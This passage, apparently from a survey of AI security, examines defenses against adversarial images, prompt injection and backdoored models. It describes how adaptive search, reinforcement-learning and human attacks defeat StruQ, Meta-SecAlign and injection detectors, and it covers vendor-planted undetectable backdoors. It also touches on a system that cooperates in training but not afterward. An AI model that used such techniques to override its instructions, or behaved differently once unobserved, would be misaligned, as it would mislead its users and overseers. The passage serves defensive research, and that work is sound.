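Changing characters also makes answers to ordinary questions less accurate. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Robey and colleagues point out that 20 queries are few compared with the roughly 256,000 that an attacker needs to build one suffix. But the attacker can reuse that suffix, while the defender has to run the extra queries on every prompt from every user.

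### When someone has tampered with the model

A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this makes smoothing useless against a dishonest vendor. The vendor can choose one target input and train the model to give the same wrong label to it and everything near it. The model then gives all the noisy copies that label, so the defender obtains a large certified radius around a mislabeled input. The affected region can be such a small part of the data that overall accuracy hardly changes. An outsider can do the same by poisoning an honest developer's training data.

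Smoothing can protect against some tampering if the defender applies it to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the argument to training labels that an attacker has changed. This requires control over training, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues' defense for such a buyer queries the model at random points from the whole data distribution. A vendor can't corrupt many answers there without lowering the accuracy that the buyer measures.

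## Training the system on what the map produces

Randomized smoothing works because developers train the classifier on noisy pictures, which are what the map will give it. Designers of other maps have often skipped this step and put the map in front of an existing system, assuming that the map's outputs would be close enough to ordinary data. If they aren't, the system receives inputs that nobody prepared it for, as when random token splits made Vicuna refuse fewer plain requests. Developers can fix this mismatch by training the system on the map's outputs or by training the map to produce inputs the system handles well.

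### Vision-language models and plain noise

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested how Gaussian noise in the picture affects three such models. They used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic classifier rated the replies, and an attack counted as successful if any of the reply's toxicity scores exceeded 0.5.

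Slight, unoptimized random noise raised the success rate from 34.8% to 44.1% for MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% for InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% for LLaVA. The models also became less helpful on ordinary questions about pictures. Four newer models had the same weakness. Stronger noise, for example, raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL from 36.8% to 46.1%.

This sensitivity limits what a purifier can do, because DiffPure doesn't remove all the noise it adds. Wang, Zuo and colleagues used it to purify pictures before passing them to a MiniGPT-4 that had no extra training, with only 50 noising steps to keep the pictures' content intact. Before purification, attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255 succeeded 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2% of the time. After purification, all three rates were about 45%, almost the same as for plain noise and still ten points above the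 rate for clean pictures. The purifier had apparently turned the three attacks into one milder problem, which the model hadn't been trained to handle.

### How closely the output resembles Gaussian noise

To check this interpretation, the researchers subtracted the original clean picture from the purified one and tested whether the difference looked Gaussian. They measured its kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution, and compared the sorted pixel differences with those expected from a Gaussian. With 50 to 150 noising steps, the differences generally met their criteria of a kurtosis between 3 and 6 and a deviation of at most 0.01 in the second test. The attacker's original alterations did not look Gaussian.

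These criteria are loose. A Laplace distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, has a kurtosis of exactly 6. More importantly, neither test measures where each value sits in the picture, and an attack depends on that arrangement. Someone could rearrange the values in a picture of Gaussian noise to spell out a word without changing either result.

In a third, more informative comparison, the researchers added true Gaussian noise of the same strength to the clean picture and passed the result through MiniGPT-4's vision encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers for the language model. The encoder's output for this noisy picture was closer to its output for the purified picture than to its output for the attacked one. The outputs for the noisy and purified pictures still differed, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that purification with few steps retains some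 adversarial information.

The likely reason is that the noise is small compared with the change the attacker can make. On the usual noise schedule, 50 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a limit of 32/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.25. The noise does not fully hide the change even in a single pixel, so most of the protection has to come from the denoiser.

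### Fine-tuning on noisy pictures

The second half of the DiffPure-VLM defense is a model fine-tuned to tolerate noise. The researchers assembled a dataset for this, Robust-VLGuard, with 4,467 general instructions to preserve the model's usefulness and 2,000 safety instructions with suitable responses. In half of the safety examples, the picture relates to the harmful request. The other half began as text-only requests, and the researchers paired 500 of them with random photographs because an attacker's picture usually has nothing to do with the prompt.

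During fine-tuning, the researchers added Gaussian noise to each picture with 70% probability, varying its standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. They trained mainly the vision encoder, which took about three hours on one GPU. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of attacks limited to 32/255 against each fine-tuned model.

| Fine-tuned model | Clean picture | Noisy picture | Attacked picture | Attacked, purified with 50 steps | Attacked, purified with 150 steps |
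|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

Neither the purifier nor the fine-tuning is enough on its own. For MiniGPT-4, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time with only the purifier, 53.7% with only the fine-tuning and 13.6% with both. Fine-tuning the model to tolerate random noise gave it little resistance to noise chosen by an attacker.

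The safety examples probably account for much of the improvement, since they also lowered the rates for clean pictures. This is clearest for LLaVA, where the researchers compared their version with one fine-tuned on an older safety dataset without added noise. The purifier brought the rate for the older dataset's version back to 51.1%, against 50.3% on clean pictures, and the rate for the new one back to 43.9%, against 43.6%. LLaVA tolerated noise fairly well from the start, so matching it to the purifier mattered less.

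Under stronger attacks, with a limit of 64/255, the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 failed on 30.3% of prompts after 50 purification steps, compared with 16.5% under plain noise. If plain noise is the hardened distribution, the error bound implies that η averages at least 0.14 on these pictures. With 100 steps, the setting the researchers recommend, the rate fell to 10.6%. InternVL2 still failed on 35.7% of prompts with 100 steps, compared with 29.9% on clean pictures.

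The attacks used projected gradient descent to find images that make the model produce harmful text. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report no attack optimized through the purifier, the kind that broke DiffPure as a defense for image classifiers. Such an attack should be easier here, because differentiating through 50 or 100 steps takes no more memory than attacking the original DiffPure did. The results therefore show that the two halves of the defense work well together against attackers who ignore the purifier, but they give little reason to expect the same rates against an attacker who targets both.

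### Training the purifier on attacks

Developers can instead leave the system unchanged and train the map. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) does this for GAN-based purifiers. It freezes the classifier, attacks the purifier and classifier together, and adjusts the purifier until the classifier labels the purified pictures correctly. Diffusion models are harder to train this way, because each attack has to run through many denoising steps.

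Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, found a cheaper method. An ordinary diffusion model learns to turn noised clean pictures back into clean ones, so DiffPure has to rely on noised attacked pictures looking much the same. ADBM learns to go directly from a noised attacked picture to the clean original. In training, the network receives

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε + c(t) · a,

where x is the clean picture, ε is the noise and a is the attacker's alteration. The factor c(t) is

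c(t) = α(t*) · (1 − α(t)) / (√α(t) · (1 − α(t*))).

Purification starts at time t*, where c equals √α(t*), so the picture contains the whole attack at the scale that noising gives it. At time 0, c is zero and the attack is gone. The network learns to estimate ε + c(t)a/√(1 − α(t)), which combines the noise ε and the attack a, so subtracting this estimate removes both.

Li and colleagues created the training attacks with three steps of projected gradient descent through the purifier and a frozen classifier. They held the noise and the time t fixed within each training step to avoid averaging over many random draws. Fine-tuning took about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

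They then attacked DiffPure and ADBM using exact gradients, with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. They attacked the adversarially trained classifier with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Both ADBM and the adversarially trained classifier had been trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

| Defense | No attack | Limit per pixel | Limit on summed change | Limit on total length |
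|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM's training improved accuracy by 5.5 points on the kind of attack it used and by 5.3 and 2.5 points on the other two. The benefit therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, unlike that of most adversarial training of classifiers. But the gains are at most two to three times the reported uncertainty, and ADBM is still far less accurate than the adversarially trained classifier on the familiar attack. Its accuracy would probably also fall if an attacker could send each picture ten times, as DiffPure's did in the tests by Kassis and colleagues.

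Li and colleagues prove that, with a single denoising step, the expected squared distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most a constant times the training loss. If the loss reached zero, purification would be perfect, whereas the corresponding bound for DiffPure can never fall below the length of the attack. However, the loss has to be small for the attack the system faces, and developers can measure it only on the attacks used in training or testing, so they still have to foresee attacks.

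### Guiding an unchanged diffusion model

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, leave the diffusion model as it is and train a second classifier to steer it. They train this guide, f, to reduce

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max D(f(x), f(x + a)),

where y is the correct label, D measures the difference between two outputs and the maximum is over all alterations a within the limit. They set λ to 6. The first term makes the guide accurate on clean pictures, and the second makes it give nearly the same output for a clean picture and its attacked copy.

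At each denoising step, the guide's gradient adjusts the picture to keep the guide's output close to its output for the input picture. This should preserve the object but not the attack, because the attack hardly affects the guide. GDMP, which did poorly against Lee and Kim's attack, also uses guidance, but only to keep its result similar to the input, which includes the attack.

On CIFAR-10, against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and averaged over random draws, robust guidance raised accuracy from DiffPure's 46.8% to 64.1%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design scored 66.0%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the guided purifier scored 45.9%, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure and 39.1% for the best adversarially trained classifier. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the guided purifier scored 68.8%, almost three points below DiffPure.

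Much of the robustness may come from the guide, which is an adversarially trained classifier. The purifier also uses a gradient at every step, so an attack that fails to differentiate through that gradient would make the purifier look too strong. The same mistake inflated MimicDiffusion's results.

Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of their patch-based purifier on attacks against the purifier and classifier together, and report that it is more robust. Every method of this kind reintroduces known attacks into a design that was supposed to work without them. ADBM suggests that this need not destroy the protection against other attacks, but it makes testing on attacks unlike those used in training more important.

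### A fixed format for instructions and data

For text, developers can match the map and the model by agreeing on a format. Prompt injection works because an application usually joins its instructions and the outside text into one string. The early telephone network similarly carried control signals and speech on the same line. A 2600 Hz tone signaled that a caller had hung up, so anyone who played that tone into the phone could make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by moving control signals to a separate channel.

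*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. An application passes its instruction and the outside data separately to a program called the front end. The front end puts each in its own section, marked with reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that would produce one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, as AWS's function for deleting tag characters does.

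The front end maps every input into a fixed format by deleting reserved markers until the data is guaranteed to contain none, whatever the attacker wrote. It also deletes every double hash sign, because attackers had some success using it as a fake marker. This is a small inconvenience for honest users, since many documents use that sign for headings.

The format doesn't protect the model until the model learns what it means. Chen, Piet and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions in the new format. They left half of the examples unchanged and added an instruction from another example to the data in a quarter of them. In the last quarter, they added a fake reply between fake markers to the data, followed by a new instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task. In every case, the correct answer responded only to the instruction in the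 proper section.

The table shows how often, in percent, an injected instruction to print a fixed phrase succeeded. TAP, which Google also used against Gemini, has a language model write and revise the attack.

| Attack | Llama, no defense | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fake reply with the real markers | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
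| TAP | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Optimized gibberish suffix | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. An adaptive attack used markers that resembled the real ones but escaped deletion, such as misspelled ones. It worked up to 96% of the time on the undefended models and at most 1% of the time on the defended ones. The training thus protected the models against the kinds of attack it had imitated, including new variants, but much less well against attacks that an optimizer or another language model had fitted to the task.

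### Learning the wrong rule

*SecAlign* (2024) changed the training by showing the model two responses to each injected prompt, one answering the user and one obeying the injection, and teaching it to prefer the first. The paper does not present the method as a complete solution by itself.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied this training to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model's success at ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email and calendars, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's real request.

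They corrected this by placing about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and having the original model write the example responses. The new model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the benchmark's standard injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before any training. The model also became better at treating instructions as text. When asked to reword a command without carrying it out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

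Optimized suffixes still worked on 47.1% of the examples in a different benchmark, down from 98.1% without a defense. Placing the injections in new positions removed one shortcut, but there could be others that the standard tests don't reveal.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions studied how much such tests miss. They attacked twelve defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computation.

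They used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly propose a text, score its effect, keep the best attempts and revise them:

- The gradient attack adjusts individual tokens using the model's weights.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.
- The search attack has a language model revise earlier attempts, using the target's replies and another model's scores, for up to 800 queries.
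- In the human attack, contestants write the text themselves.

The table gives the success rate of the best automated attack in the main tests. The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four detectors are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% |
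| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on a fixed format | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on a fixed format | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
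| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Repeats the run with another request and compares the agent's actions | 95% |

The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew how the defense worked. When the attacker didn't know this, the search still succeeded 76% of the time. The figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested each defense the way its original paper did, and those tests differ.

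Against StruQ, the attacker learned to add text before the data. This text made the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. Across the trained defenses, most attacks imitated system-level instructions. They didn't need the reserved markers because ordinary words in the data section were enough.

For Meta-SecAlign, the search used 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The benchmark's standard injection succeeded in 5% of them and the search in 96%. In successful cases, the search needed a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the same Llama model without the training. The defense made attacks somewhat harder, but needing 37 queries would deter hardly any attackers.

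Putting the PIGuard detector in front of Meta-SecAlign lowered the search's success rate to 64%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 73.2% to 38.1%.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants defeated all 40 challenges, each of which combined an AgentDojo task with a model and sometimes a defense. The organizers gave the models pseudonyms and did not tell contestants which defenses were in place. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and earned more points for shorter attacks.

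Human contestants and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. The fairest comparison is with the three contestants who attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

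The group as a whole had a success rate of 100%, but in the contest's published results, between 0% and 44% of individual submissions succeeded, depending on the model and defense. Against MELON, the rate never exceeded 2.4%. Even at 2.4%, an attacker needs only about 42 attempts on average to succeed once.

### Why the format is not enough

The attack succeeded even though StruQ's front end worked as designed. The format guarantees where the untrusted text begins and ends, but doesn't limit what the text contains. The hardened distribution covered only particular contents in that format, mostly ordinary data with someone else's instruction attached. If the model fails on at most about 2% of such inputs, as in the original tests, and an attack succeeds every time, η must be at least about 0.98 for the attacked inputs.

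Prepared statements solve a similar problem for databases. A program sends the command and the user's data separately, and the database's code ensures that the data is never run as a command. A language model processes both with the same network, and no rule in its software prevents it from following instructions in the data. It relies instead on learned behavior, which training can strengthen.

In commercial models, this habit depends heavily on the content. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues put injections from two benchmarks in tool output, which developers train these models to trust less. GPT-5 followed 0.2% of the injections from AgentDojo but 52.6% of those from SEP, which adds extra instructions to ordinary text-processing tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. The models had apparently learned to resist suspicious tool use much better than an unrelated question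 in a document.

Some designs do enforce the separation in software. CaMeL, for example, has the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add actions. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because the attack would certainly have failed in most of the scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks. An agent that must read an email to find out what to do next can't complete its plan in advance.

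### Putting stronger attacks into the training

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. In their view, only training that searches for new attacks as the model improves has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. This search takes a lot of computation for text, because optimizing even one suffix requires many queries.

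The 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* extends the method to newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B, where training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injections from 26.7% to 2.2%. But it accepts the main criticism, stating that the trained models remain vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, including the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, and that prompt injection "is not solved". It points to two 2026 successors aimed at adaptive attacks: SecPO, which uses adversarial training, and SecOPD, which trains a model on its own responses.

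The revision also reports that Meta-SecAlign's training, which used only text, left Qwen3.6-27B vulnerable to an attack that hides instructions in pictures. Some of the same researchers helped develop the attack.

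## Random self-reduction: querying the system only on random-looking inputs

Training a system on a map's outputs narrows the gap between the inputs its builders prepared it for and the inputs it receives, but an attacker can search for inputs in whatever gap remains. For some mathematical tasks, random self-reduction closes the gap completely. The defender replaces the attacker's input with several queries that each look random, then calculates the answer from the system's replies.

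*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces random self-reduction to 1984, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali used it to show that certain encryption schemes were hard to break on average if the underlying problem was hard in the worst case. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later used it to correct faulty programs.

### Correcting a faulty program

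Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, i.e., it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered independently at random. To add x and y, a defender picks a random number u from 0 to n − 1 and calculates

C(x, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The inner calls give x + u and y − u, and the outer call adds them, so u cancels. For example, to add 17 and 25 modulo 100 with u = 60, the program calculates 17 + 60 = 77 and 25 − 60 = −35, which is 65 modulo 100. It then calculates 77 + 65 = 142, which is 42 modulo 100.

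Each call has about a 15% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of the three fails is at most about 45%. This bound is worse than P's average failure rate, but it holds for every x and y, including a pair that P always gets wrong. Because the bound is below one half, the defender can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the majority answer. At a failure rate of 45%, the majority of 101 repetitions is wrong about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

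This version works only if the errors are scattered. The call P(x, +, u) always contains x, so an attacker who could choose where the errors fall would make P fail whenever the first number is x. The defender can prevent this by hiding both numbers, since x + y = (x + r) + (y + s) − (r + s). P adds the pairs (x + r, y + s) and (r, s), each of which is uniformly random, and the defender does the final subtraction. This doesn't help with addition, because a defender who can subtract can also add, but the same method works for functions that are much harder to compute.

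### Linear functions

If f is linear, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and therefore

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

When r is uniformly random, so is x + r, because adding a fixed x only reorders the possible values. The chance that a query fails therefore equals the model's error rate on random inputs, wherever an attacker has put the errors.

Suppose that each input is three bits, that addition works bit by bit modulo 2 (so adding and subtracting are the same), and that f adds the first and third bits. The right answer for 110 is 1. An attacker has changed the model so that it answers 0 for 110 and is right on every other input. The table shows what happens for each r when a defender wants to know f(110).

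| r | 110 + r | Model's answer for 110 + r | Model's answer for r | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 001 | 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 111 | 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For six of the eight values of r, the model never receives the bad input and the combined answer is right, so repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote gives the correct result. With 20-bit inputs and one bad input, only two of about a million values of r would send the model the bad input. In general, if the model is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε, and voting works whenever ε is below one quarter.

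Polynomials need more queries. Along the line of points x + tr, a polynomial of degree d becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in the single variable t. Its values at d + 1 points on the line therefore determine its value at t = 0, which is f(x). For degree 2, the formula is

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Erata and colleagues cite Richard Lipton's 1989 result that random self-reduction works for every polynomial of degree d over a finite field with more than d + 1 elements. A finite field is a finite number system that allows division.

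### Hiding the input without losing its meaning

Coverage and preservation conflict in an ordinary map because a single transformed input must reveal nothing about how the attacker wrote the original but still carry everything needed to answer it. Random self-reduction instead spreads the input x over several queries, such as r and x + r, where r is chosen uniformly at random. Each query on its own is equally likely to be any input, so neither reveals anything about x. Together they determine x, and the defender, who knows both, can recover the answer.

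The same property protects private data. Erata and colleagues describe a weak device that needs a calculation done on a secret x. It sends x + r to one powerful computer and r to another, and neither can recover x as long as the two don't communicate.

In the error bound, η is exactly zero for each query, and H is the uniform distribution over all inputs, not just those that mean m. This removes a serious weakness of the earlier guarantee, under which an attacker could pick a meaning that the system handled badly. Here, the attacker's choice of x doesn't affect the distribution of any single query, so one measurement of the model's overall accuracy is enough for every x.

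### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues applied self-reduction to the case where a buyer gets a model from an untrusted vendor. Two of them had shown in 2022, with Michael Kim and Or Zamir, that a vendor can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) summarizes the strongest result from that earlier work, in which a small secret change to any input can make the backdoored classifier give the wrong label, and even a buyer who reads all the weights can't distinguish it from a clean one. The result assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is hard, and covers a simple kind of model built on random features.

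*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a newer construction for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. An attacker chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z, so that adding z to any input hardly changes the output. With enough compression, the backdoored networks are so close to honest ones in total variation distance that even someone with unlimited computation can barely tell them apart. Without z, nobody can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

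Some backdoors are less well hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training data. A defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples of the rule as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. But a vendor who controls the random choices in training, or writes the weights directly, is not limited to poisoned labels. A buyer who suspects nothing will also rarely have labeled examples of a secret trigger.

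### Security as canonicalization

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define security without reference to detection. They treat a backdoor as a malicious choice among the many models that can be accurate on the same task. Their defense, called a mitigator, has to turn every sufficiently accurate model into essentially the same clean model, much as Unicode normalization turns equivalent spellings into one.

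Let D be the natural distribution of inputs and their labels, and let f̃ be the vendor's model, with an error of at most ε₀. The mitigator can query f̃ and, in some versions, draw labeled samples from D. It produces a model g that must satisfy two conditions, except for a negligible chance of failure:

- The error of g on D is at most ε₁.
- The distribution of g is nearly the same as a clean distribution G that depends on D but not on f̃.

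The strictest version measures the difference between the distributions of g and G by total variation distance, as η does.

The definition has to hold for each f̃ separately, with only the mitigator's samples and random choices varying. This matters for the networks built by Bogdanov and colleagues, which as a population look almost exactly like honest networks, although their maker holds a key to each one. A mitigator that returned these networks unchanged would fail the definition, because g would depend entirely on f̃.

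A buyer can check the accuracy of f̃ with random labeled samples, so the only security assumption is about the task, whose true labels must have a suitable structure and be outside the attacker's control. The definition guarantees that the attacker has had almost no influence on g's mistakes, but g may still be wrong about any particular input. Mitigation must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could train one instead.

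A local mitigator calculates only the answer a clean model would give to one input, which can take much less work than producing a whole clean model, as a global mitigator does.

### Cleaning a whole model

The global method of Goldwasser and colleagues works on inputs made of n values that are each +1 or −1, drawn uniformly. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the n values. They call a function τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size. The mitigator has three steps:

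1. It queries f̃ with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all parities with large weights, and lists those above a cutoff of between τ/2 and 2τ/3.
2. It estimates the weight of each listed parity from fresh labeled samples, ignoring the weights in f̃.
3. It outputs the sum of the listed parities with their new weights.

The attacker can't influence the list. Suppose that f̃ and some τ-heavy function h both predict the labels with a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². Then each weight in f̃ is within τ/3 of the same weight in h. A parity that appears in h therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in f̃, while any other parity has at most τ/3. So the algorithm returns the same list for every f̃ that is this accurate. The new weights come from nature's labels.

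For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, this takes polynomial time, whereas the standard way of learning them from samples takes time that grows roughly like n^(log n). The drawback is that f̃ has to be very accurate. With yes-or-no labels, its error rate can be at most (τ/12)². For decision trees of depth 3, τ is 1/4, so f̃ can be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. The tax office's fraud model, with its 90% accuracy, is wrong on one input in ten, which is far too many.

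### Cleaning one answer at a time

The local methods handle numerical inputs when the labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Splitting the attacker's input x* into u and x* − u no longer works, because the inputs have a limited range. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1 and x* is 0.01. For 99% of the values of u, x* − u is negative and the model's output is meaningless. For the other 1%, x* − u lies between 0 and 0.01, a region so small that a vendor could corrupt the model's outputs throughout it with little effect on overall accuracy.

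Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through the input x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the whole domain. The mitigator fits a straight line to the model's answers at these points and extends it to x*. It repeats this and takes the median, so a minority of corrupted answers can't move the result far.

Suppose the domain is an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 with x* at its center. To sample the second point correctly, the mitigator has to draw its distance r from the center with probability density n·rⁿ⁻¹, which puts most points close to the surface. If r were drawn uniformly, the point would have a 50% chance of being within 1/2 of the center, but a uniformly random point in the ball has a chance of only 2⁻ⁿ.

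Both points are then far from x* but at nearly the same distance from it, so extending the line to x* magnifies small errors by a factor of about n. To get an answer within δ of the clean one, the mitigator needs f̃ to be within δ/(20n) of the linear function on most inputs. With 100 input values and a tolerance of 1, that is 1/2,000. But the mitigator needs no labeled samples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples at least proportional to n.

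An attacker can still move the answer within the tolerance. A refined version uses labeled samples to measure and subtract any constant bias in f̃, assuming the noise in the natural labels isn't malicious. The attacker then can't shift the average answer, and the magnification falls from about n to about n^0.9.

For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator uses d + 1 points on the line, and the magnification can reach the order of (nd²)^d. A mitigator that has to recover the polynomial's true value cannot avoid a large factor. For example, on the ball of radius 1, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) equals 1 at the center, but with n = 10,000 and d = 4 it is below 0.0001 on all but about one part in 7 × 10²¹ of the ball. A model that always answers 0 would be accurate to 0.0001 almost everywhere but off by 1 at the center.

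### What structure the task must have

Randomized smoothing fails against a dishonest vendor because the vendor can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near x*. In a 100-dimensional ball, the region within half the radius of the center makes up only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so corrupting the answers there has no measurable effect on accuracy. But to make the majority vote wrong in the two-query method for linear functions of bits, a vendor would have to corrupt the answers on at least a quarter of all inputs, and the buyer would notice.

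No mitigator can beat retraining for every distribution of inputs. The argument uses a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman about learning algorithms that can query the function they are trying to learn. If an algorithm has to work for every distribution, it must work when the whole population is one large random sample. But a learner who holds that sample already has every label in it and can answer the algorithm's queries itself. Queries to f̃ therefore save essentially nothing in general, even when the vendor is honest and f̃ is perfect. The positive theorems avoid this by assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed.

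The labels need structure too. If each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs had a random label, the labels a mitigator had seen would tell it nothing about the rest, so it could do no better than memorize them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator with k samples and q queries, where k and q are each at most 2ⁿ/4, would then do no better than one with a constant multiple of k + q samples. These limits apply to mitigators that can only query f̃, and don't settle whether reading its weights could help.

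### Detecting a randomly chosen trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who can read the model. They define defendability through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
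4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The class is ε-defendable if some defender wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues assume the opposite, that nature provides the distribution and the attacker picks the input. They also require only a clean answer, whereas the defender in this game must in effect determine the honest function's exact label for the given input.

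If computation is unlimited, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 50%, which is the chance of losing by guessing. The defender repeatedly trains a new function on a small random sample labeled by the suspect function. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so the defender takes a vote among the new functions and rejects the input if the suspect function labels it differently from the vote.

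With limited computation, every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that general circuits of polynomial size can't be defended efficiently, because an attacker can scramble the program to hide a change to it. For small decision trees and uniform inputs, a defense can be much faster than learning, because it only has to check the depth of the leaf that gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more, so an answer from that depth is suspicious.

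Christiano and colleagues intend the game as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates in training but not afterwards. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because such a system's bad behavior wouldn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Defenses based on retraining are also less convincing against such a system, since a similar training process produced the bad behavior.

### How many natural tasks qualify

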